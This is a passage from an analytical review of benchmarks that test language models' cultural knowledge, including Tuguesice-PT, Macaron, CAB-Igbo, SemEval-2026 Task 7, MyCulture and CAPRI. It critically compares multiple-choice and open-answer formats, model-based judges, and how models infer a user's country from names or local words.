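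For comparison, the researchers translated 232 BLEnD questions into Portuguese and supplied Portuguese answers. They ran both tests twice, once with the question alone and once with an instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context. None of the questions had answer options.

| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, with instruction | BLEnD, question alone | BLEnD, with instruction |
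|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 40.4% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 54.7% |

When given only the question, the 70B Gervásio beat the 70B Llama by 14 points on Tuguesice-PT but by less than two on the BLEnD questions. Branco and colleagues conclude that their test is better at separating specialised models from general ones. This is right for the 70B models, because the difference on Tuguesice-PT is about four times its standard error, while the gap on BLEnD is well within chance. The gaps between the two 8B models are also well within chance on both tests.

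But the advantage disappears once the instruction names Portuguese culture. Llama 70B then scores 63.3% and Gervásio 70B 60.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the extra training had taught Gervásio many new facts about Portugal, it should still be ahead. The training seems instead to have changed which country the model answers about by default. A general model asked about the republican revolution may answer about Brazil, which has many more Portuguese speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores also fit this explanation, rising from 36% without the instruction to 78% with it. The first score therefore greatly understates its knowledge of Portugal.

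Branco and colleagues describe the higher scores as inflated by a hint from outside the model. That makes sense for testing how a model answers Portuguese users who don't mention their country, but the scores with the instruction are a better measure of what the model knows. Developers need both sets of scores to tell whether a model has the wrong default, which an instruction may be enough to fix, or lacks the knowledge and needs more training or access to a search engine.

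The test has limits as a measure of culture. Many of the guidelines' approved examples are about national history, such as the first king, rather than customs. A reply is scored as correct if it contains the exact answer. A correct answer in other words therefore counts as wrong, while a reply that gives both the Brazilian and the Portuguese date counts as right.

### Macaron's reasoning templates

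None of these tests isolates reasoning from a custom to a consequence. In *Macaron*, Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) tried to control the reasoning each question requires by writing 100 question templates with gaps for local content. Each template is labelled with one or more of seven types of reasoning (mathematical, commonsense, causal, temporal, logical, spatial and multi-hop, which combines two or more steps) and one or more of 22 aspects of culture, such as food, naming and funerals.

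Two native speakers from each of 20 countries filled in the templates in English. They supplied a correct answer and three distractors from the same culture, then translated the whole item into their own language. This produced 1,977 items in two languages. Three other native speakers answered every item in the local language, and on average all three chose the same option for 90.9% of them.

The researchers also turned each item into a true statement, using the correct answer, and a false one, using a distractor. Counting both languages, each item has six versions, for a total of 11,862.

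Mathematical questions were the hardest type for 20 of the 21 models. Causal questions were usually the easiest, often together with commonsense ones. The differences between individual templates are large:

| Template | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which country a friend with a given surname probably comes from | 92.5% |
| What clothes to pack for a given place in a given month | 85.4% |
| How many of four foods belong to a given category | 42.3% |
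| How many of four presents suit a wedding in a given culture | 37.5% |
| How many provinces are smaller than a given province | 35.8% |

The five hardest templates are all "how many" questions. Elsetohy and colleagues suggest that these are difficult because a model has to both retrieve obscure local facts and then count them correctly.

The scores by cultural aspect are harder to interpret. Naming was the easiest aspect, at 92.5%, and objects and units were the hardest, at 52.9%. But the naming score is the same as the surname template's score, so it probably reflects one easy question form rather than good knowledge of naming customs.

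Comparing the paired languages isolates the effect of language better than comparing Global PIQA's two sets, because the content of each item stays the same. The closed models that reason step by step before answering scored 82.4% on the multiple-choice questions in English and 81.1% in the local languages. Open-weight models dropped from 60.4% to 53.6%. The large language penalty that Shen and colleagues found has mostly gone for the best models, at least in these 20 languages and dialects. Some commercial models still show a clear drop, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 70.5% to 63.8%.

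Pairing the true and false statements exposes another problem. A model that accepts every statement is right half the time without knowing anything. Elsetohy and colleagues therefore also counted an item as correct only if the model judged both of its statements correctly:

| Models | Single statements | Both statements |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 78.4% | 62.1% |
| Standard models | 71.7% | 48.4% |
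| Other open-weight models | 56.6% | 18.2% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |

The open-weight models in the third row did better than random guessing on single statements but worse on pairs. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score below chance, so these models must often have given the same reply to both statements, whatever the content. A score of 57% on true-or-false questions can therefore come largely from a tendency to agree or disagree.

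### Recall in questions labelled as reasoning

A label such as "causal" describes the inference that the template's writer had in mind, but a model may answer without making it. The question about what to pack calls for inferring suitable clothes from the climate, but travel guides state the answer outright for many destinations. Another template, about how many small units make up a larger one in a traditional system of measurement, only requires remembering a number. Elsetohy and colleagues describe the easiest templates as mostly "single-step cultural associations".

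Faulty recall could also explain many of the failures. To count the suitable wedding presents, a model has to judge four presents. If it judges each correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right only 37% of the time (0.78⁴), which is close to the actual score, even if it never miscounts. This estimate is simplified, because two mistakes can cancel out and a model can guess. Still, low scores on such questions don't show that models reason badly about culture, since moderately unreliable knowledge of presents would be enough to produce them.

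If most questions needed several reasoning steps, models should score much higher when they write those steps out. Step-by-step reasoning raised the overall score of Gemini 3 Flash from 83.9% to 86.5% and that of DeepSeek V3.1 from 68.6% to 75.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 75.7% to 71.2%. These mixed results suggest that much of the benchmark doesn't depend on long reasoning. They don't prove that the models rely on recall alone, because a strong model can combine two facts without writing anything down, and writing can also help a model recall facts.

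The objection is weaker for the "how many" questions. An annotator's particular list of four presents is unlikely to appear in the training data with the right count, so a model can't recall the answer as a single fact. It has to recall something about each present and combine the results. Combining them is simple, though, and recalling the facts is probably harder.

Two changes to the questions would help separate reasoning from remembered facts. Researchers could ask whether each present is suitable, and then state in the prompt which ones are before asking how many there are. A model that fails the original question but answers correctly when given the facts was missing knowledge. Researchers could also describe an invented custom and ask what follows from it. Since nobody has written about that custom, a model could answer correctly only by reasoning from the description or by guessing.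 Macaron does neither, so its scores for each type of reasoning are best read as scores for questions of that form.

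## Whether picking the right option shows understanding

Macaron's questions ask a model to choose or judge answers that somebody else wrote, but people who ask a chatbot about a custom rarely supply four possible answers. A question can demand different things of a model:

- *Recognition* is picking the correct answer from a list.
- *Production* is giving the correct answer without a list.
- *Explanation* is saying what a custom means or why people follow it.

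One argument is that a high multiple-choice score can hide a model's ignorance of a custom. The model only has to rank the correct answer above the distractors, which it can do by knowing the custom or by ruling out implausible options. When users ask a question without listing options, the model has nothing to rule out, so a model that picks the right option 95% of the time may give them the right answer much less often.

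If a model picks the right option but can't produce the answer on its own, that doesn't prove it guessed. People often recognize the right word when they couldn't have thought of it unaided, and we would still say that they know something about it.

### CAB-Igbo

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) presents CAB-Igbo, a benchmark in which models answer each question both with and without options. Without options, they must explain their answer in two to four sentences. Each of the 296 questions exists in English and in Igbo, which about 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak. The questions cover food, festivals and religion, family, proverbs, etiquette and funerals. For example, one question is what it means when a kola nut, which has a role in Igbo hospitality, breaks into exactly five parts. The researchers drew on community sources,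 and native speakers checked every item.

The researchers gave each of the 888 distractors one label:

| Type of misunderstanding | What the distractor does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Western default | Applies assumptions such as individualism | 292 |
| Shallow description | Describes the surface of a custom but misses its meaning | 256 |
| Ethnolinguistic substitution | Gives a Yorùbá or Hausa practice | 174 |
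| Pan-African generalisation | Gives a stereotype of Africa as a whole | 166 |

One item is about the proverb "E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke", which means people share resources among the extended family first and the nuclear family afterwards. The Western distractor is that resources "must be strictly divided into equal individual portions", regardless of family hierarchy, to promote "absolute egalitarianism". Uzor and colleagues reason that a model choosing this option has replaced the Igbo family order with Western individualism.

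However, a model could reject this option without knowing the proverb. Words like "strictly" and "absolute" often mark a wrong answer in tests, and few proverbs promote absolute egalitarianism. A harder distractor would reverse the order, so that each household provides for itself first and then helps its relatives. Many Western readers would find that order natural, and the wording would not suggest that the option is wrong.

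### Choosing and explaining on the same questions

Uzor and colleagues tested eight models in three language conditions. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Options, all English | Options, Igbo question with English instruction | Options, all Igbo | Accuracy of explanations (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 90.2% | 91.1% | 0.06 |
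| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 90.7% | 74.4% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.1% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 0.01 |

The multiple-choice scores cover all 296 questions and include prompts that asked the model to answer as a particular person, such as a married woman from Imo State. The explanations cover a sample of 59 questions, and their prompts did not assign such roles. The last column averages the three language conditions. A native-speaking linguist scored the explanations from 0 to 2 on accuracy, cultural depth, quality of language and suitability, without knowing which model had written them.

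On those 59 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. GPT-4o mini's figures were 87.0% and 2.3%, and none of the other models gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time.

Difficulty with Igbo doesn't explain this. When everything was in English, the linguist classed 93% of the explanations as mainly fabricated and 4% as correct, yet seven of the eight models picked the right option at least 96% of the time. The exception, GPT-OSS 20B, often reached its output limit while reasoning and returned an empty reply, but it was right on 97.0% of the questions it answered.

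The English multiple-choice scores are suspiciously high. Llama 3 8B Lite, a small model, scored 96.8%, far above the 76% that GPT-4 scored on BLEnD's items about Northern Nigeria. The two benchmarks cover different peoples and topics, but it is hard to believe that such a small model knows Igbo ritual that well. More likely, the correct answers are easy to tell from the distractors. A choices-only test would check this, but Uzor and colleagues don't report one.

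The high scores also make the distractor labels less informative, because a model that is right 99% of the time makes about three mistakes in 296 questions, too few to reveal a pattern. The researchers don't report how often models chose each type of distractor. Their evidence about the kinds of error comes mostly from the linguist's labels on the explanations. In English, the most common fault was fabrication, followed by shallow description and Western defaults.

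### Effects of language and option order

Llama 3.3 70B's multiple-choice score fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% in Igbo. Most of the drop came from translating the instruction, since the model scored 91.6% when the question was in Igbo and only the instruction was in English. Uzor and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model is fluent but lacks cultural grounding, but it may have misunderstood how to reply rather than what the question meant. A linguist later found minor phrasing problems in the Igbo instructions, which the researchers left unchanged.

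Changing the language affected the explanations differently. For six of the eight models, accuracy did not differ significantly between English and Igbo questions, though it was already close to the minimum in English. The quality of the language was significantly lower in Igbo for five models. The two smallest Llama models often repeated a few words over and over in Igbo, so their scores there reflect their inability to write the language and are weak evidence of what they know about the culture.

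Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, with accuracy rising from 0.24 in English to 0.58 with Igbo questions and 0.78 with everything in Igbo. It may have learned about these customs mainly from Igbo texts. The original wording of a proverb or the Igbo name of a ritual may also be a better prompt than an English translation.

Changing the order of the options lowered the scores of four models by a statistically significant amount, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Gemini's loss was small, since the reported test statistic corresponds to a net loss of about 11 answers out of 888, or 1.2 percentage points. The researchers tried only two orders, so they may have missed larger effects. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to answer as a particular person had a larger effect, raising its score by about 10 points regardless of which person was specified. An instruction like that can't supply missing knowledge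 of Igbo customs, so a multiple-choice score can change considerably while the model's knowledge stays the same.

### How much the Igbo result proves

Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned Igbo culture in any language, and that multiple choice rewards pattern matching. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. Even if we count only the 59 questions as independent, the standard error of Gemini's 26.0% is about six percentage points. There is more doubt about what the explanation score measures.

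The published averages show that few explanations were partly correct, so requiring a fully correct one makes little difference to the results. Gemini's mean accuracy of 0.531 over 177 explanations is 94 points in total. Its 46 fully correct explanations account for 92 of these, at two points each, so only two explanations must have received one point and 129 none. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini gives four fully correct explanations, three partly correct ones and 170 zeros. Counting partly correct explanations as correct would raise Gemini's share only to 27% and GPT-4o mini's to 4%.

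The result therefore depends on the zeros. The marking scheme reserves zero for answers that are "completely incorrect, fabricated, or blank" and gives one point for surface-level or partly accurate ones. Shallow description was the second most common fault in English, so we would expect more scores of one. The linguist was also told to give the lower score when in doubt. With only one person marking, we can't tell whether nearly all the answers deserved zero or whether another Igbo speaker would have given many of them a point. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan a study with two raters.

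The marks for accuracy and cultural depth were also identical for all 1,415 explanations. Uzor and colleagues argue that a wrong answer can't be culturally rich. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the identical marks for correct answers, which can still lack cultural depth, particularly when the prompt asks for a concise answer. The linguist more likely made one judgement and entered it twice.

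The suitability mark also adds little. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS 120B, its average is within 0.003 of the share of fully correct explanations plus half the language mark. Giving a fluent answer one point for suitability, and a second point if it was also correct, would produce this pattern. The four marks seem to amount to two judgements, one of language and one of content.

The explanation task also requires more than the one fact a model needs to pick the right option about the kola nut. A good explanation includes several sentences of accurate detail, and one invented detail can spoil an otherwise correct answer. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, removing the options and requiring an explanation. Marking whether each reply contains the keyed answer separately from marking its explanation would show how much each change contributes.

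People can also know a culture without being able to explain it. Many use a proverb correctly or follow a funeral custom but couldn't say why in terms that would satisfy a linguist. The researchers did not ask Igbo speakers to write explanations for the same linguist to mark, so nobody knows what score an ordinary speaker would get.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini are also several generations behind the current models, so their scores are out of date. Gaps between formats persist in some newer models, though. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test about food that includes pictures of dishes, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 96.2% of the four-option questions correctly. It scored 23.7 points lower on yes-or-no questions about whether a single pairing was correct. After the correction for guessing, the two scores are about 0.95 and 0.45. People scored only 87% on the yes-or-no questions, so these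 are harder for everyone. *CulturalMenuBench* cautions that comparing the formats can't fully separate difficulty from a failure to use knowledge.

The Igbo result still shows that a score above 95% on these options is poor evidence that a model can explain a custom's meaning to a user. Establishing that the models have almost no knowledge of Igbo culture would require a second rater and a human baseline.

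### Automated judges

Paying native speakers to mark open answers is expensive, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the explanations of the seven other models and compared its marks with the linguist's:

| Criterion | Linguist's average | Judge's average | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
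| Cultural depth | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Language | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Suitability | 0.77 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. The judge agreed with the linguist about the language but gave about ten times as many points for accuracy as the linguist did. The difference was especially large for GPT-OSS 120B, whose explanations received 1.11 from the judge and 0.07 from the linguist.

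If the linguist is right, Gemini 2.0 Flash could explain only about a quarter of the questions itself, so it would often lack the knowledge to notice an error, which would explain its leniency. But only one person marked the answers, so the figures could partly reflect the linguist marking too strictly.

Other research supports the suspicion about model judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites earlier work in which these judges agreed less with people when answers contained culturally specific details. It recommends treating language skill and cultural knowledge as separate abilities.

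The good agreement about language may not carry over to other studies. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The judges' and speakers' marks correlated at 0.46 for grammar but at only 0.16, not significantly different from zero, for the overall correctness of the Bashkir. In CAB-Igbo, a third of the answers were in English, and many of the Igbo ones were endless repetitions. Those are easy to tell from fluent text, but judging between two passable Igbo texts would be harder.

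Training a judge for the task helps somewhat. In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to find and explain cultural errors. They took human-checked answers from nine benchmarks, including BLEnD and CulturalBench. For the faulty examples, they used the benchmarks' wrong options or had a language model insert mistakes. The best of the trained models correctly judged whether a text had an error about 80% of the time, and GPT-5 was more than 10% less accurate.

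That test set had equal numbers of faulty and correct texts. Suppose instead that one answer in ten has an error, and that the judge is right 80% of the time on both faulty and correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 180 of the 900 correct ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be justified. Such a judge can help people decide which answers to check, but it can't replace them. The errors it was trained on may also be more obvious than those models make by themselves. *JuICE* (2026) addresses this by comparing judges with people who marked the wrong passages in models' long answers.

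### Short answers in SemEval-2026 Task 7

Short-answer questions can test whether a model produces the right answer without asking for an explanation or using a judge. *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, a competition based on BLEnD that drew 62 teams, had one track with four options and one with short answers. The benchmark, extended to more languages, covers 33 pairs of a language and a place, such as Basque in the Basque Country. On the new data, the best ranked short-answer system averaged 59.5% and the best multiple-choice system 94.8%.

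These averages cover different sets of places, and different teams won the two tracks. The organisers also ran GPT-4.1 with simple prompts on both, which allows a closer comparison:

| Place | Short answer, local language | Short answer, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |
| Australia | – | 72.0% | 90.3% |
| Ireland | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Bulgaria | 60.2% | 57.0% | 99.2% |
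| Basque Country | 46.0% | 53.6% | 93.2% |
| Morocco | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |

Guessing can't explain much of the difference. GPT-4.1's average on the multiple-choice track was 92.7%, which is still 0.90 after the correction.

The format can also change which place a model seems to know better. GPT-4.1 scored 15 points higher on Australia than on Bulgaria with English short answers, but nine points lower on Australia with multiple choice. In the original BLEnD, though, the two formats ranked the places in nearly the same order. The distractors are answers from other countries, and British or American answers are probably harder to rule out for Australia than for Bulgaria. If so, the multiple-choice score partly measures how much a place differs from the others in the benchmark.

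Some of the gap comes from how the organisers marked the short answers. In some languages, software first removed accents or reduced words to their dictionary forms. A reply then had to match an answer that local people had given. The organisers deliberately avoided measures of similar meaning. A croissant and a piece of cake are similar breakfast foods, but if people in a place eat only one of them, the other is wrong.

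Exact matching can therefore reject a good answer because of an unexpected word ending, a synonym, or a custom that none of the annotators mentioned. When people checked one team's Persian answers, they rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer had. If exact matching lowered GPT-4.1's score by as much everywhere, its true average would be about 78% instead of 59.5%, still some 15 points below its multiple-choice average. This correction is probably too large, since Persian words take many forms and English words take few. The multiple-choice track also left out questions with several correct answers, so its questions may have been easier.

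Open questions don't prevent memorisation either. On the older BLEnD questions, which have been public since 2024, the team that won the short-answer track scored between 94% and 100% for nearly every place, including 100% for China. It averaged 59.5% on the new questions. The organisers suspect that developers had trained some models on the published questions. The winning system also looked up information in a database, which could have supplied published answers too.

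### MyCulture's closed and open formats

Hew, Low and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for Malaysia in *MyCulture*, with 1,326 questions in Malay in each format. All 14 models did worse on the open version, by 17 to 43 points. GPT-4o, the best of them, fell from 67.9% to 38.4%. Hew and colleagues conclude that closed questions make models look more competent than they are.

Their open format doesn't require production, however. One question gives four statements about traditional Malaysian food:

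1. *Nasi lemak* (rice cooked in coconut milk) comes with *sambal* and egg.
2. Satay comes from Thailand.
3. People prepare *rendang*, a meat dish, for celebrations.
4. Traditional cakes are popular only in Sabah.

Statements 1 and 3 are correct. In the closed version, the model chooses among four combinations: 1 and 3; 1, 2 and 3; 2 and 4; or 1, 3 and 4. In the open version, it sees the same statements and must name exactly the correct ones. Both versions test recognition, but the closed one allows shortcuts. A model that knows satay isn't from Thailand can discard two combinations. The remaining two differ only in the statement about cakes, so the model needs two facts instead of four.

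Like CulturalBench's Hard version, the open version gives no credit for partly correct answers. If a model judged 79% of single statements correctly and its errors were independent, it would score about as low as GPT-4o. The drop is therefore compatible with fairly good but unreliable knowledge.

There are 15 ways to select at least one of four statements, so random guessing succeeds 6.7% of the time. Hew and colleagues put the chance at 1.6% for arranging four events in order and 0.17% for matching two lists of four. Those two figures are too low for a model that uses each event once or pairs each item with a different partner, because it has only 24 possible answers and so a 4.2% chance of guessing correctly. In the published examples of both types, the items are already in the right order, so a model that kept that order would be correct.

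The answer format also affects scores. MaLLaM Small, a Malaysian model, scored 61.5% on the closed questions and 19.5% on the open ones, but its open score rose to 38.3% when the researchers made it use a fixed output format. Almost half of its 42-point drop therefore had to do with how it wrote the answer. DeepSeek-V3's score instead fell from 37.2% to 2.9% because it didn't follow the fixed format.

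### Knowledge that models recognise but don't produce

Some experiments suggest that models have knowledge they fail to produce. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on myths from ten cultures. In the multiple-choice version, the ten options were counterparts of the same story element, one from each culture. All fitted the topic equally well, so choosing correctly required knowing which belonged to which culture. Models chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but produced the right answer only 26% of the time without options. A simple classifier using the models' internal states identified the right answer 79% of the time.

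In this case the models scored high on multiple choice because they had learned the association and the options helped them use it. The format was also much better designed for testing this knowledge than CAB-Igbo's, because a model couldn't rule out any option by its tone or topic.

If the knowledge is there, a better prompt should bring some of it out. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that picked the right option for a culture-specific expression but then mistranslated it. The researchers then had models list such expressions, explain them and suggest translations before translating the whole sentence. This consistently improved the translations, although the models received no new information. A developer who sees a gap between formats can try this approach before concluding that the model needs more training data.

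### Whether scores predict useful help

Users seldom want an isolated fact about a culture. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) criticises benchmarks for treating culture as trivia and argues for testing models on any task that depends on cultural context, including writing emails. A knowledge score would still be useful if it predicted performance on such tasks, but there is only weak evidence that it does.

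In *TALES* (2025), models misrepresented Indian customs in stories but answered 77% of the questions about such customs correctly in English. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B often identified a taboo correctly and then failed to respect it. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) found a near-zero correlation between cultural knowledge and how respectful the answers were in every model. Nearly all the knowledge scores were above 80%, and a range that narrow can hide a relationship, but answers were no more respectful where accuracy was above 80% than where it was below 20%. Being respectful is only one part of being helpful, so a knowledge score may still predict how accurate a model's factual advice is.

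Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, argue that models need something other than a larger stock of facts. No model can know every custom, so it has to be able to deal with cultures it doesn't know. A later paper, *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (2026), tries to measure this ability in eight models, using 170 countries and nine subjects such as food, religion and currency. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes the method:

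1. The researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives to each possible answer.
2. They compare these probabilities between countries, which shows which countries the model treats as similar.
3. They calculate how many distinct patterns the comparison contains and how strongly the countries agree.
4. They compare the result with the rankings of 80 people from 16 regions, who judged how much each subject varies between countries.

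House numbers look much alike everywhere, while nearly every country has its own currency. Food falls in between, because neighbouring countries share ingredients and ways of cooking. But all eight models treated each country's cuisine, like its currency, as if it had nothing in common with the others. A model could make this mistake and still answer every question about national dishes correctly.

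*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* tested whether its measure predicts useful help by having six models recommend recipes in 1,200 conversations. GPT-4o played users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and an automated judge scored how well the recipe suited the user and how hard the model had tried to understand them. The Llama models, which had done well on the new measure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. The Gemma models did worse, although they had done well on older tests of facts. The paper concludes that its measure predicts useful help better than the older tests do.

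This result is promising, but with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Several of the models also belong to the same families, so the result may only show that Llama models make better recipe advisers than Gemma models. Seven of the volunteers rated some of the conversations, and their rankings were similar to the judge's, but they found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés. A stronger test would use more model families and real users with their own problems.

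### Choosing between the formats

The main advantage of multiple choice is its low cost. Uzor and colleagues scored 78,144 multiple-choice replies automatically, but could afford to have only 1,415 explanations marked, covering a fifth of their questions. The scoring is also the same for every model and doesn't depend on a judge's mood or knowledge. Researchers can therefore repeat a question with a different country, language or order of options and attribute a change in the score to that difference.

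Open answers are closer to what users receive. They also let a model make mistakes that no test-maker thought to offer as a distractor, such as inventing a ritual. Their scores depend more on the marking, as the Persian answers and the Igbo explanations show. A strict scorer can understate a model's knowledge as much as easy options overstate it.

Multiple choice is usually better for comparing many models or settings, provided that the distractors are hard to rule out. To estimate how often a user will get a correct answer, researchers need open questions and at least two local raters, even if the sample has to be small. They can check whether multiple-choice scores track open-answer scores by asking the same questions in both formats, as CAB-Igbo does. The two scores tracked each other poorly in CAB-Igbo. AfriqueQwen 14B and Llama 3.3 70B scored within half a point of Gemini 2.0 Flash on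 the English multiple-choice questions, but Gemini's explanations earned more than five times as many marks for accuracy as those of either model.

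## How models read a setting given only by a name or a holiday word

People who ask a chatbot for advice seldom state their country, so the only sign of it may be a name or a local word. One question in AMAMMERE, the test that compares Ghana and the United States, works this way. Kojo is married with two little kids, and the model has to say how he can make "Bronya" feel more magical for his family. It has four options:

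- decorate a Christmas tree with lots of presents underneath, and put ornaments and lights on the house and porch
- take the family to the North Pole
- make sure there is enough food, drinks and fun games
- leave bite marks in the cookies that the children put out for Santa

Bronya is the Ghanaian word for Christmas, and Kojo is a common name in Ghana. The correct answer is the food, drinks and games. Acquaye and colleagues explain that Ghanaians emphasise the communal side of Christmas, and that the country's Christmas trees usually stand in institutions rather than private homes. Five of the seven models whose answers they print chose the decorated tree instead, including Llama3-70B, which did best on the test as a whole.

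The two correct answers, from Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B, may not reflect greater knowledge of Ghana. Llama2-7B's explanation was that everyone would enjoy food and games, and Gemma-7B's only restated the question. Seven models guessing at random would get one or two answers right on average.

### Why a model might choose the tree

A wrong answer here has at least four possible causes. Follow-up questions could tell them apart:

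| Possible cause | Follow-up question that the model would fail |
|---|---|
| It doesn't know the word | What does "Bronya" mean? |
| It translates the word as "Christmas" and loses the setting | In which country does Kojo probably live? |
| It infers Ghana but doesn't know the custom | How do families in Ghana usually celebrate Christmas at home? |
| It knows both but doesn't connect them | None of the above |

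The models' explanations are most consistent with the models having missed the Ghanaian setting. Llama3-70B justified the tree as part of "the Christmas season", Mistral-7B referred to the holiday season, and none of the five models that gave an explanation mentioned Ghana. But a model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Three of the four options also mention a Christmas tree, Santa or the North Pole, so a model that had never seen the word "Bronya" could have worked out the holiday from the options.

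Acquaye and colleagues did not ask follow-up questions, so the cause is unclear. They also do not report whether the instruction that produced these answers named the setting, as two of their three instructions did.

### Inferring the setting and answering for it

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, describe what a model should ideally do with an implicit cue:

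P(*y* | *X*) = Σ over *B* of P(*y* | *X*, *B*) · P(*B* | *X*)

Here *X* is the text, *B* is a possible setting and *y* is an answer. P(*B* | *X*) is the probability the model assigns to a setting given the text, and P(*y* | *X*, *B*) is the probability it assigns to the answer given the text and that setting. The model multiplies the two for each setting and adds up the results.

Suppose that Ghana and the United States are the only possible settings, and that two invented models answer many questions like the one about Bronya:

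| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives to Ghana | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Probability of the key if the setting is Ghana | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the key if the setting is the United States | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score | 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 70% | 0.70 × 1.00 = 70% |

Model A is weak at inferring the setting, and model B is weak in knowledge of Ghanaian customs. Adding "in Ghana" to every question would raise A's score to 90% and leave B's at 70%. Teaching both models every Ghanaian custom would raise B's score to 100% but A's only to 77.5%.

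A model that infers the right setting but doesn't use it to answer will score lower than the formula predicts. If a third model gave Ghana a probability of 0.95 and otherwise resembled A, the formula would predict a score of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%. If the model scored 70%, the missing 16 points would come from its failure to use the setting it had inferred. To detect this failure, researchers have to measure how often a model infers the right setting, how often it answers correctly when told the setting, and how often it answers correctly from the cue alone.

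### Units of measurement as a test

Miao and colleagues made these comparisons with CAPRI, a set of 4,992 English conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation concerns a picture and ends with a question about it, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. The users come from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

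In 3,672 of the conversations, the correct answer depends on the user's units of temperature, distance, speed, area or currency. Countries standardise these, so the answer key doesn't depend on a vote, unlike the key for Christmas customs. The researchers left out the United Kingdom where British usage is mixed, as with distances. They put the question in a picture because a written description might have suggested a unit.

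Each conversation comes in six versions with different amounts of information about the user:

| Version | What the model sees besides the picture |
|---|---|
| Question alone | "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" |
| Neutral conversation | A conversation without signs of a country |
| One cue | The conversation up to the first cue, such as the name James, Zhang Wei or Antoine, and then the question |
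| Two cues | The conversation up to the second cue, such as a phone number in the national format, and then the question |
| Full conversation | Both cues and the rest of the conversation |
| Stated country | The neutral conversation with "I am from France" or the equivalent |

Other cues include postal codes, mains voltages and shops such as Fnac, a French retailer. The researchers asked the models where the user was from and, in a separate run, had them answer the user's question. For the second task, they told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background, but didn't tell them to work out what that background was. They marked an answer correct if it used the right unit, even if the model had misread the thermometer.

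The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models with up to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. After a neutral conversation, they almost never named the right country, but they gave a correct unit in 30% to 60% of cases. One cue raised their accuracy on the country to about 80%, but accuracy on units rose much less. With two cues, they almost always identified the country but were still less accurate on units. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model except Llama 3.2, which seems unable to match countries with their units.

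The two scores have different baselines, so the size of the gap means little by itself. Most of the ten countries use metric units. A model that always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations, whereas a model that always named the same country would be right in about 10%. A high unit score is therefore weak evidence that a model adapts to the user. Prices are a better test, because no two of the ten countries share a currency.

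Some cues also reveal the user's units directly. In a conversation about two cats on a patio, the user says it feels like at least 75 °F or 25 °C. A model can copy those units without inferring a country. Such cues should make the unit task easier, so they can't explain why the models lag on it.

To check that the cues were clear, Miao and colleagues had people who had lived in each country play the chatbot. They gave a suitable unit 91% of the time, and 75% of the time in control conversations with cues for an American user. The people answering for Israel were right in 97% of the Israeli conversations but only one of the ten American ones, which suggests that they were using Israeli units regardless of the cues. The researchers also removed participants who got most of their answers wrong, which raises the averages. The models' success at naming the country is better evidence that the cues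 are clear.

### Instructions to infer the country first

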